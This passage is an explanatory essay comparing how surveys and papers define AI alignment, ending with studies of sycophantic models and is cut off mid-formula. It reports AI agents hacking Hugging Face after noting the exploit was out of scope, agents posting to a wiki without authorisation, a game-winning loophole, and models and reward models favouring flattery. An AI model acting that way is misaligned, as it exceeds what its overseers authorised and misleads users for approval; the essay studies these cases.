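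One criticism of the inner/outer division that Ji and colleagues report is that people mean different things by it, and the surveys do use it differently. Tianhao Shen and colleagues classify RLHF as a method of outer alignment, because it turns people's preferences into a training objective. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review led by a different Shen, counts efforts to make systems follow instructions and preferences as progress on inner alignment. Tianhao Shen and colleagues also illustrate inner alignment with a system that wins a game through a loophole which "technically satisfies its objective" but violates the spirit of the game. By their own definitions this looks like an outer failure, since the system pursued the objective it was given and that objective was faulty.

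The other criticism is that the division singles out problems that designers may not have to solve. Langosco and colleagues mention earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when designers trained them on a proxy for it. A chess teacher might similarly reward a beginner for keeping her pieces, although the object of the game is checkmate. In such cases the system does better because its training objective differs from what the designers want. Under Tianhao Shen and colleagues' definition, the mismatch would still be a failure, because both objectives must agree with human values. They do caution against a strict dichotomy, because it is sometimes unclear which kind of failure has occurred.

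Ji and colleagues replace the division between outer and inner alignment with one based on what researchers do. "Learning from feedback" roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and "learning under distribution shift", which covers how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training, roughly corresponds to inner alignment. This makes research papers easier to sort but helps little with sorting failures. In one of their own examples, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gives a detailed but harmful answer. If labelers would have scored the answer low, the model seems to have learned the wrong goal. If labelers had been favoring detailed answers, the problem was in the feedback. Ji and colleagues concede that the distinction can be vague.

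### The gap where "human values" should be

Tianhao Shen and colleagues admit that their definition is "somewhat imprecise" because it doesn't say what human values are. They attribute the omission to the social and technical difficulty of the problem. When discussing what developers should train language models to do, they say a full treatment of values is beyond their scope and adopt helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the goals.

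The surveys define "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" fairly specifically. A helpful model performs harmless tasks clearly and efficiently. An honest one is accurate, makes its uncertainty clear and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one politely refuses harmful requests and produces no harmful content, whatever the input. Developers can train and test for these goals more easily than for "human values", but the goals are not a neutral summary of what people value. For example, relatives in some families expect a doctor to keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient, so a model that always favours candour reflects only one side of a disagreement about values.

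The vagueness also weakens their objection that Christiano's definition is too general. Christiano meant his definition to be narrow. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he wrote that he had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right word, but that some term should separate this problem from others such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". A definition that mentions human values includes at least the first of these and probably the second. He thought broader definitions were defensible, but he considered many of the extra problems less urgent and expected them to need quite different techniques.

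In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called his version "intent alignment" and gave a stereotypical example of misalignment in which an AI system wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Tianhao Shen and colleagues worry about the same case. They say that inner alignment should guarantee that a model "is intrinsically trying to do what its designer wants it to do", which is almost Christiano's definition. They object that nearly all models already meet his definition, but if that were true, there would be little inner alignment left to study.

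### RICE

Ji and colleagues write that AI alignment aims to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values", and that it is more concerned with the systems' objectives than with their capabilities. They continue to revise the survey, and this wording is from the fourth version, dated February 2024.

They spell the definition out in four objectives, abbreviated as RICE. A hospital system that decides which patients a doctor should see first can illustrate them:

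- Robustness: the system works reliably in varied conditions and under deliberate attack. It should still rank patients sensibly in an epidemic unlike anything in its training data.
- Interpretability: people can understand its reasoning, and the system does not conceal it. A doctor should be able to find out why one patient came before another.
- Controllability: people can direct the system and intervene. The hospital should be able to overrule it or switch it off.
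- Ethicality: the system respects moral standards and the values of its society. It should not rank patients by race.

Ji and colleagues contrast RICE with the goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which they consider a narrow standard of safety. They present controllability and robustness as additions to that standard.

The relation between RICE and the definition it is meant to spell out is less clear. Ji and colleagues describe the four as characteristics that an aligned system should possess, but also as "intermediate objectives in service of alignment". The hospital's system could rank every patient exactly as the doctors intend and as medical ethics requires without anyone being able to explain how. It would then meet the definition of alignment but lack interpretability, one of the four characteristics. Interpretability is probably better understood as a means of finding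 out whether a system is aligned. On that reading, a paper about interpretability contributes to alignment research, but making a model interpretable does not in itself make it more aligned.

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, think that training of this kind can achieve only "weak" alignment, even if it gradually produces systems that meet the RICE objectives better. "Strong" alignment requires a system to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions. Weak alignment may be enough for privacy, because a developer can list the kinds of data a system must not reveal, but Khamassi and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list for dignity.

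Khamassi and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three correctly discussed dignity when a question mentioned it, for example in a scenario where a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa orders an Indian man off the pavement. Four further scenarios raised values only by implication. Of the twelve results, one was scored as a success, two as mixed and nine as failures. These tests used very few questions and systems from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. They do show why a definition based on behaviour needs to specify the situations in which the behaviour counts, since the same system could look aligned or misaligned depending on whether the question contained the word "dignity".

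Khamassi and colleagues accept that a system could meet all three conditions for strong alignment and still be misaligned, if it ranked values differently or intended harm. A good con artist, for example, understands values, intentions and effects very well. The three conditions therefore describe a competence that alignment may need, but something else has to make a system use it well.

### Forward and backward alignment

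Ji and colleagues divide alignment into two phases. *Forward alignment* is the training phase, which covers learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. RLHF is the typical method of learning from feedback for language models. Researchers who work on feedback start with a given situation and the system's behaviour in it, and study how to supply and use judgements of that behaviour. Those who work on distribution shift study whether a system that behaved well in training will continue to do so elsewhere. One of their methods is to train a system on inputs that people have designed to make it fail.

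*Backward alignment* covers assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is aligned, through safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and study of the network's inner workings. Governance means the rules for developing and using AI, including government regulation, companies' internal policies and outside audits. Despite the name, Ji and colleagues want backward alignment to take place before, during and after training, and again once the system is in use.

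A set of "alignment requirements" links the phases. The requirements specify which forms of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality people want from a system, in which settings, and how to measure them. Forward alignment trains a system to follow the requirements, and backward alignment checks the system and revises the requirements for the next round of training. Suppose a company requires its assistant to refuse all questions about drug doses. After release, the company discovers that parents can't get help in emergencies, so it changes the requirement to allow answers about common medicines and trains the next version of the assistant on the new rule.

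This is a sensible way to develop a product, and unlike most definitions, it assumes that people will get y partly wrong at first. But alignment must then mean more than being "aligned with the requirements", because otherwise a company whose assistant failed a test could align it by deleting the test. Revising the requirements improves alignment only if the new ones are closer to human intentions and values than the old ones, and the cycle does not specify who should judge that. Ji and colleagues discuss possible ways to answer this elsewhere, including methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences fairly.

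### What separates alignment from AI safety?

Ji and colleagues' definition of alignment includes government regulation and defence against attack. They still regard alignment as a large part of AI safety but not the whole of it, and they discuss two problems that lie on the boundary.

One is malicious use. If a model helps a terrorist with a biological weapon, they say, this might not count as an alignment failure, because the model did what its user intended. The other is competition between developers. A company that wants to test its system thoroughly may fear that a rival will release one first. Each company then acts in its own interest, and everyone is less safe.

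Both boundaries fit poorly with the rest of the survey. In discussing robustness, Ji and colleagues say that an aligned language model "ought to refuse requests to behave harmfully". By that standard, and by the objective of ethicality, the model that helped the terrorist was misaligned. They partly resolve the conflict by saying that such a model is aligned with its user but not with universally held human values. This is the right way to put it, but it means that misuse is outside alignment only when alignment is judged against the user's intention, and their definition also mentions values. They also say that preventing the worst effects of competition could require national and international policies, and they count governance, including international coordination, as part of alignment.

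Their remark that alignment concerns objectives more than capabilities is a better boundary. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist because its camera failed in fog, that would be a safety problem, not an alignment problem. Robustness blurs this line too, because Ji and colleagues apply the term to both a system's capabilities and the correctness of its objective. They acknowledge that the boundary between alignment and safety has gradually blurred. When they announced the survey online as *AI Alignment*, one reader described it as "a grab bag of things" while praising it.

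Other surveys define the scope of alignment differently. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as one of five categories of safety, alongside data safety, model safety, prompt safety and "safety at scale". Its alignment category mostly covers ethics, moral values and the methods for training models to respect them. The table compares where three surveys put the same four topics. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

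| Topic | Tianhao Shen and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | Attacks on aligned models | Robustness, an objective of alignment | Prompt safety |
| Understanding how a model works | An aid to alignment | Interpretability, an objective of alignment | Model safety |
| Supervising systems that exceed human abilities | Outer alignment | Learning from feedback | Safety at scale |
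| Law and regulation | No chapter | Governance, part of backward alignment | Outside the five categories |

Ji and colleagues count research on jailbreaks as alignment work, Chua and colleagues treat it as a neighbouring safety problem, and Tianhao Shen and colleagues treat it as the study of weaknesses in models that are already "aligned". In the last case, "aligned" can only mean that a model has been through alignment training, since a model that a clever prompt can turn against its developers' wishes does not reliably agree with human values. Because the surveys classify research differently, a claim that spending on alignment has doubled would mean little unless readers knew which survey's categories it used.

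### Aligning people to AI

In the definitions above, only the AI system changes. Hua Shen and colleagues argue in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this view is too static, because people's values and habits also change as they use AI. They define bidirectional alignment as a framework of two connected processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means "integrating human specifications to train, steer, and customize AI". "Aligning humans to AI" concerns "human cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI", and is meant to help people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

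They base the framework on a systematic review, although they later retitled the work as a position paper. They started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 in machine learning, language processing and human–computer interaction. Following PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for such reviews, they selected 411, which a team of 13 researchers classified. They considered what models produce but left out research on the networks' internal representations, so the review can't show how researchers use "alignment" there.

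For the first process, Hua Shen and colleagues take human values as the target and describe them in far more detail than Tianhao Shen and colleagues do. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification of values that people hold in many cultures, and add values they found in the papers they reviewed. Their list has 69 values in 12 types. No paper they reviewed examined certain values on the list, such as loyalty or protecting the environment. The two types they added, usability and "human-likeness", include convenience, customisation and transparency. Listing convenience beside honesty makes "aligned with human values" a weaker claim than it sounds, although people certainly want convenience from software.

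Their wording also departs from Gabriel's, which they rely on. They write that AI systems should do what people morally ought to do, whereas Gabriel writes of what the systems themselves ought to do. This may be a slip, but the two can differ. For example, a man may have a duty to visit his sick mother, but that doesn't mean his chat assistant ought to send her a message in his name.

The second process is the more unusual part of the proposal. Hua Shen and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that AI researchers considered effective were not useful to people trying to detect a system's errors. Another study found that AI assistance changed how writers thought about writing, how they worked and how well they performed. A definition of alignment that covers only the model would leave out both results.

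Alignment is harder to define in this direction, though part of the definition is straightforward. When a user learns that a chatbot is good at grammar and bad at recent news, x is her understanding of the chatbot and y is what it can do. The standard is accuracy, which a researcher could test by asking her to predict the chatbot's mistakes. She doesn't have to adopt any of the chatbot's goals.

"Adapting" has no such standard. Suppose managers use a hiring program that undervalues older applicants, and after two years the managers undervalue them too. They have adapted to the AI, and a survey might find that the program now matches its users' values almost perfectly. Hua Shen and colleagues would not want to call this a success, since they stress that people should be able to criticise AI systems and stop harmful behaviour. But their definition includes both criticism and adaptation and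 doesn't say which should take priority. Ji and colleagues treat a similar case as a hazard. They describe recommender systems that shape users' preferences and so change the inputs designers use to judge those systems. If users' values can move towards the system's, agreement between them is no longer evidence that the system serves people well. A definition that allows this also needs a test of whether the change was for the better.

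### Alignment for a particular context

*Scopes of Alignment*, by Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM (2025), says that most research aims at one general set of values for everybody. It calls alignment an "empty signifier", a term that different groups have adopted for different goals. It also quotes a joke by a researcher named Lipton that people now define alignment so broadly that the entire history of technology counts as alignment research.

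They propose defining the scope of alignment along three dimensions. *Competence* is the knowledge, skills or behaviour that developers want to instil. *Transience* is how far alignment depends on circumstances. "Semantic" alignment applies at all times, like a duty not to steal, while "episodic" alignment is tied to a time, place or role. *Audience* is whom the model is for, which can be one person, a small group, a community or all of humanity. For example, an office assistant that waits for a manager's approval before booking a flight shows episodic alignment of its behaviour for the members of one organisation.

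This has practical advantages. Varshney and colleagues argue that developers can retrain a whole model for values that always apply, but need something lighter for rules that vary with the situation, such as small add-on components that they can switch while the model is in use. A narrow claim is also easier to check. An auditor can find out whether an assistant waits for approval before booking flights, but would struggle to test whether it shares human values. Varshney and colleagues also expect people within a well-chosen scope to disagree less, which would let developers avoid some conflicts of values without settling them.

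Including knowledge and skills is more doubtful. One of the skills they mention is turning a text into a hip-hop rap. If teaching a model to rap is alignment, the word covers every way of making a model fit for a purpose, and Lipton's joke applies to their proposal too. They could have kept the dimensions of transience and audience while restricting alignment to behaviour.

Narrowing the audience can also hide disagreement. Varshney and colleagues imagine a mental health assistant for use in the United States and China. The American version would emphasise the individual and private conversation. The Chinese version would favour solutions that involve family and community, and relatives might need access to what it produces. But people within a country disagree about such things. A system aligned for China in this way would poorly serve a woman in Shanghai who wants to talk about her depression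 without her parents finding out.

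## How often papers say what they mean

Unlike the papers discussed so far, many don't define alignment, or they promise agreement with "human values" without describing any. Two teams have reviewed large numbers of papers on value alignment, and other researchers have tried to explain why the word stays vague.

### An audit of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers to find out what "values" meant in each. They started from four heavily cited papers on learning from human preferences, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count and discarded any that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

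Two of the co-authors then answered the same 13 questions about each paper. Most questions offered two answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases. One was whether the paper treats values as preferences, which people's choices reveal, or as principles, such as truth or human rights. Another was whether it describes values "thickly", as part of the life of a society, or "thinly", as quantities to calculate with. The researchers had assumed that papers on value alignment would define values, and added a question about this only after a first reading.

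The table gives their main results, with the rate at which pairs of annotators agreed on each question.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Maximises a utility function | 87% | 84.2% |
| Does not identify whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% |
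| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% |

Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rates they list average about 70%. Even 75.1% on the first question is less than it sounds. Two people who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

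κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. These figures give about 0.25, and Smart and colleagues, who averaged over pairs of annotators, report 0.22. Kappa can understate agreement when most answers are the same, and another statistic that allows for this gives 0.50. The 79% is therefore rough, but it supports "most", because more than half of the sample would still not define values even if every paper the annotators disagreed about did.

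Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a paper says what it means. If a paper's stated goal is to align a model with "human values such as helpfulness and honesty", one reader could count the two examples as a description of those values, while another could see only a list.

Some of the other numbers are harder to interpret. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If both figures counted papers, those 29 would be the other 23%, and about 126 papers would have had human raters, more than the total of 94. The charts in their paper pool all annotators' answers, so some percentages may count those answers instead of papers.

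The choice of sample also affects the result for preferences. All four starting papers are about learning from preferences, so most papers that cite them will use preferences too. A sample that started from Gabriel's essay on the possible targets of alignment would probably contain more principles. Smart and colleagues make a similar point about utility, noting that RLHF maximises a reward by design.

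They go further and argue that anyone who optimises for preferences is committed to a view of values as individual, static and abstract. This doesn't follow, since the InstructGPT team used the method without claiming to capture human values in general.

Some papers leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues, for example, quote the heading "No need to solve human values" from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that developers can stop a very capable model from causing catastrophes without first settling what people value.

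### A review of 172 papers

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed a different part of the literature, with more work on machine ethics and groups of interacting agents. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers in English up to November 2023 and found 734. They kept 128 after screening and added 44 from the bibliographies of those papers.

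McKinlay and colleagues labelled only 85 of their 172 papers in full. One person first labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172. The team then removed 87 papers, including those that dealt mainly with governance, the moral status of machines or a single value, and the same person labelled the rest in full. The team started without a theory and grouped the labels into six themes: the motives for and approaches to value alignment, its challenges, the values themselves, how people and machines reason, how they work together, and how to design and test systems.

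McKinlay and colleagues describe the definitions in this literature as "diverse and often shallow". Some writers define value alignment as coordinating objective functions, the numerical goals of the people and machines involved. Others state a broad aim without saying how to reach it, and one group is mainly concerned with which norms, or rules of conduct, a society should prefer. McKinlay and colleagues also cite three papers that give no definition, and complain that readers cannot tell how such work relates to the problem.

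The review can't show how often papers lack a definition, because McKinlay and colleagues selected papers that at least attempted one, which excludes most of the papers that lack one. It does show that definitions vary widely even among papers that attempt them.

They propose that value alignment is "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Its purpose is to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, while allowing for the mental limits of people and machines and balancing the demands of groups with different values. This fairly describes what the researchers in their sample work on, but as a definition it has no standard for success. The bank in the earlier example could run such a process for years, with consultations and revisions, and still have an assistant that pushes customers towards expensive loans.

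### Alignment as an empty signifier

One explanation for the vagueness is that it is useful. Varshney and colleagues called alignment an "empty signifier", an argument that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues had earlier set out in full in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023). They take the idea from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, for whom an empty signifier is a term with no fixed content, which different groups fill with their own. In an election campaign, for example, voters who want lower taxes and voters who want better hospitals can both support "change", provided that nobody specifies what will change. Laclau also thought that such terms serve power, because one group's meaning comes to pass for everyone's.

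Kirk and colleagues argue that the claim "AI should be aligned with human values" has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to it, and people have taken it to be about standards, wants, motives, intentions, expectations or the prevention of suffering. The term can stay this vague only while the discussion is abstract. To train a model, somebody has to hire annotators and write their instructions, which means deciding which behaviour counts as aligned and what the words describing it mean.

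The framework records those decisions. The first is which dimensions of behaviour to collect data on. These can be broad, such as which answer is better, or specific, such as honesty. The second is who defines them. Under a prescriptive approach, the designers write detailed guidelines for annotators to apply, while a descriptive approach lets annotators use their own understanding.

| | Broad dimensions | Specific dimensions |
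|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive definitions** | Annotators choose the best summary, following guidelines on what a good summary contains | Annotators judge safety by objectives that a company has derived from its own AI principles |
| **Descriptive definitions** | Visitors to a website choose the better of two answers, by any criteria they like | Annotators choose the more harmless answer and decide for themselves what "harmless" means |

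If two annotators apply the same guidelines and disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, or the guidelines are unclear. But disagreement is part of what the designers wanted to learn if they asked for the annotators' own views. Kirk and colleagues found researchers confusing these two cases. One 2019 paper calls the evaluation of summaries subjective, and on the same page treats differences between annotators as noise that averaging might remove.

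### The framework applied to one dataset

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, along with the comparisons they had collected. Kirk and colleagues classify this dataset as specific and descriptive. Bai and colleagues chose the dimensions, helpfulness and harmlessness, but wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks) "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

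Anthropic's researchers decided that helpfulness and harmlessness mattered, and a small number of crowdworkers in the United States decided what those terms meant. Kirk and colleagues point out that the dataset does not account for the annotators' identities, although its content depends on their interpretations.

Suppose a user asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous. One crowdworker prefers an answer that gives the number with a warning, because people need to store medicines safely. Another prefers a refusal, because the user may be suicidal. A descriptive dataset records both views of harm. But a reward model gives each answer only one score, so training removes the disagreement without anyone deciding which crowdworker was right.

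Several of the papers that Smart and colleagues audited train or test models on this dataset. If such a paper claims that its model is better aligned with human values, those values are these crowdworkers' interpretations of two words that Anthropic chose. Those interpretations may be adequate for comparing two training methods, but a claim about human values is much broader.

The framework has limits. Someone has to decide where each dataset belongs in it, and Kirk and colleagues call their own placements imperfect. Some dimensions need less defining than others. Kirk and colleagues cite a Polish dictionary from 1745 that defines a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is, and the length of an answer is similarly clear. The framework also covers only data collection, so it can't describe the objective a model ends up pursuing.

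They recommend "knowing and reporting your coordinates" rather than any particular combination. Their extreme example of a broad and descriptive approach is a 2023 paper that asked annotators to judge how much an edited answer improved "alignment with human values" without defining the term.

### Two meanings at once

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that words like "alignment" are a problem because they have two meanings at once, rather than none. In public discussion, alignment suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values or social goals. In technical work, it usually refers to narrow proxies such as a reward model or a set of constraints. Developers can therefore suggest that a system is ethical while committing only to a result on a particular test.

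Polysemy occurs in all natural languages, and most of it is harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy *strategic* when speakers communicate more than one sense of a word and can later deny one of them. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", for using a technical term to evoke its everyday meaning, then retreating to the technical one when challenged. Suppose a company advertises its most aligned model yet, and a journalist finds that it gives cruel advice to bereaved people. The company could reply that "aligned" referred to the model's win rate with paid raters, which had risen.

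They do not claim that speakers plan this. An engineer can use "alignment" sincerely in its narrow sense, and the effect on outsiders is still foreseeable. This concession makes their account more plausible but weakens the word "strategic", which now applies equally to a marketing department and a careful researcher using her field's standard term.

LaCroix and colleagues note that when an older, rule-based program did something its developer had not intended, people called it a bug, a humbler term than "misaligned", which suggests a clash between the values of people and machines. They also recall that in the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything.

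Their evidence for "alignment" is thinner than for some of their other examples. They cite news headlines that rely on the everyday meaning of "hallucination" and "agent", but none for "alignment", and they didn't test how policymakers understand the term. Smart and colleagues offer a possible example. Citing earlier work by one of them, they report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI, its method of training on feedback guided by written principles, is value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that claim. If that is right, a public institution treated a description of a training method as an assurance about the product.

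Strategic polysemy better describes most of the definitions in the surveys and research papers, because they have some content, even if it varies from one paper to another. "Empty signifier" is closer to the truth for slogans about aligning AI with humanity, which commit nobody to any particular test.

Critics of the technical usage can add to the confusion by giving readers another meaning to keep track of. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, object to its "narrow and normative definition" and use the word for a general concern with finding rules in, or imposing them on, the relationship between language and automation. Their history of the problem, which may be illuminating, includes postwar Soviet research on the statistics of language.

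### Is alignment well defined?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes the stronger claim that alignment is not well defined. His first argument concerns judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its developers would have been delighted, but if Transformers later contributed to some great harm, a standard based on consequences would make the system misaligned long after it had finished its work. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, under which courts judge people by what they could have known when they acted. If nobody fixes the intention in advance, people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended, and "misalignment" then means only that something went wrong.

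The alternative is to fix a target beforehand, and Großmann sees three problems with that. Suppose a school district wants a tutoring program aligned with the community's values. It has to decide whose values count if parents, teachers and pupils disagree. It also has to find out what those people want and how the program's lessons will affect the children. And after ten years the community may want something else from its schools, partly because of the program. He calls this "performative target shift".

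Even a narrow target involves such choices. In 2016, researchers trying to rid a language system of gender bias removed its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

These arguments show that "aligned with human values" is incomplete, but the alignment relation can still be well defined. "Taller" also needs a second term, yet height is well defined. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. He also discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which would avoid the need to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible, but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

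### Operational definitions of misalignment

Organisations that have to report incidents cannot wait for that agreement. Großmann cites OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published on 16 September 2026, and an August 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. By his account, both count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called the event a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same, and that they should continue.

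Here x is what a system does, and y is what the people responsible for it authorised or intended. This definition is much easier to apply than one based on human values, because an investigator can compare an agent's actions with its permissions. In the Hugging Face case, the agent's own text shows that it had represented the limit before going past it.

Leaving harm out of the definition can change which incidents a company reports. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted in early September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that people had barely edited for a decade. Hardly anyone was using the site, so a company that reported only harmful behaviour might not have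 reported the episode. The definition Großmann describes would include the episode if nobody had authorised the posts.

The phrase "otherwise unintended" is the weak point, at least in this summary of the definitions. If an agent deleted the wrong folder because two folders had similar names, the deletion would be unintended and so would count as misalignment, although Christiano would call it an honest mistake by a system that was trying to help. An organisation that counted every such error would fill its reports with ordinary bugs. To count only deliberate violations, it would have to establish what the system was trying to do, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

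Outcomes can still help investigators decide where to look. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, and then to assess whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain it. OpenAI uses the change in mood only to select conversations for closer inspection, and does not train the model to keep users cheerful. This avoids the mistake Großmann describes, as long as the standard for "misaligned" does not depend on how the user felt.

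### Progress without an agreed definition

Perhaps papers don't need a shared definition of alignment, as long as each one states what it measured. AI research is some evidence for this. LaCroix and colleagues mention a survey by Legg and Hutter that discusses more than 70 definitions of intelligence, yet people have built better chess and translation programs without agreeing on one. Großmann similarly concedes that developers can manage conflicting objectives without first resolving them.

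The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact everyday term with a precise one, as scientists often do. LaCroix and colleagues list his criteria for the new concept, which should resemble the old one and be exact, fruitful and simple. As an explication of "alignment", a win rate does well on the last three criteria but badly on resemblance, because a flattering model can have a high win rate. By Carnap's standards, this is a reason to rename the measure but not to stop using it.

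The two reviews only partly show whether alignment papers state their measures. Smart and colleagues found that 90% of their sample treated values as measurable, so most papers presumably had some measure. But only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, though some used AI models as judges and had no people to count. In addition, 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

But a paper can fail to define values and still describe its measure exactly. Suppose it reports that a named AI judge preferred the new model's answers to the old model's on 60% of 800 published requests. Smart and colleagues would count it among the 79%, but another laboratory could repeat the test. They didn't ask about the annotators' instructions, the rival model or the choice of requests, so their audit can't show how many papers leave values undefined but describe their measure exactly. McKinlay and colleagues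 didn't count how often papers report these details either.

Neither team tested whether missing definitions slow research down or lead to errors. Researchers would have to compare how often other laboratories can reproduce results from papers that state x, y and a measure, and from papers that do not. It would also help to follow the citations of a single result and record how often citing papers restate "our raters preferred these answers" as "the model is aligned with human values".

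Stating the measure helps researchers more than other readers. A specialist can look up the details of a win rate, but an official choosing software for a public archive will probably read only the company's summary. LaCroix and colleagues therefore argue that caveats and footnotes are not enough when a misunderstanding is predictable, and that researchers should choose plainer terms. This would be easy in many abstracts, because "raters preferred its answers" is shorter than "it is better aligned with human values".

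## Whether the definitions can be pursued together

Suppose a developer releases a chat model that wins 60% of preference comparisons against its predecessor, partly because it flatters people. A woman tells it that she left her sister's wedding early because the speeches bored her, and asks if she was wrong. The old model would have suggested that she apologize, but the new one answers that she was right to put herself first, and most judges prefer that answer. The table applies four definitions of alignment to the new model.

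| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference fitting | Better aligned than its predecessor | Judges prefer its answers |
| Outer and inner objectives agree with human values | Misaligned, probably on the outer side | The reward favours flattery, so a model that pursues the reward faithfully will flatter |
| RICE | Misaligned on ethicality, though it may be robust, interpretable and controllable | Ji and colleagues list sycophancy among undesirable behaviours, beside deception |
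| Bidirectional alignment | Misaligned with humans; unclear whether humans are aligned with it | The target is values, not preferences, and users may adapt to the model while criticising it less |

The new model is judged favourably only under preference fitting, and even that result depends on the judges. The model might lose if the developer told them to put honesty first. The verdict under RICE is also disputable, because ethicality depends partly on a society's values and many societies approve of tactful lies.

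The definitions that count flattery as misalignment also call for different repairs. Under the outer/inner definition, the developer should change the reward. Hua Shen and colleagues, who proposed bidirectional alignment, warn that designers often use human overseers' approval as an easy substitute for what they want, and that systems then find loopholes in it. They would also want users to learn to recognise flattery. Ji and colleagues call the underlying problem "feedback-induced misalignment", a term that would make little sense if alignment meant fitting feedback.

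### Evidence on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. The prompts included general requests for advice, descriptions of potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that all 2,000 posters had behaved badly. They used a language model to classify the answers, then calculated what share of those that took an explicit position endorsed the user's action.

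They report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the reported gap was 48%, so the models' rate would be about 87%. On the forum posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model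 more and often described it as "objective" or "honest".

The experiments did not include a neutral model, so some participants may have been reacting against criticism more than enjoying praise. The models in the first part of the study are no longer the newest. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic described its latest models in December as "the least sycophantic of any to date", though this is the company's own assessment. The main limitation of the wedding case is that participants rated the answers they saw instead of choosing between two. A higher average rating makes it likely that people would choose the flattering answer in a comparison, but doesn't establish how often.

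Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

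In the notation used earlier for RLHF, let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

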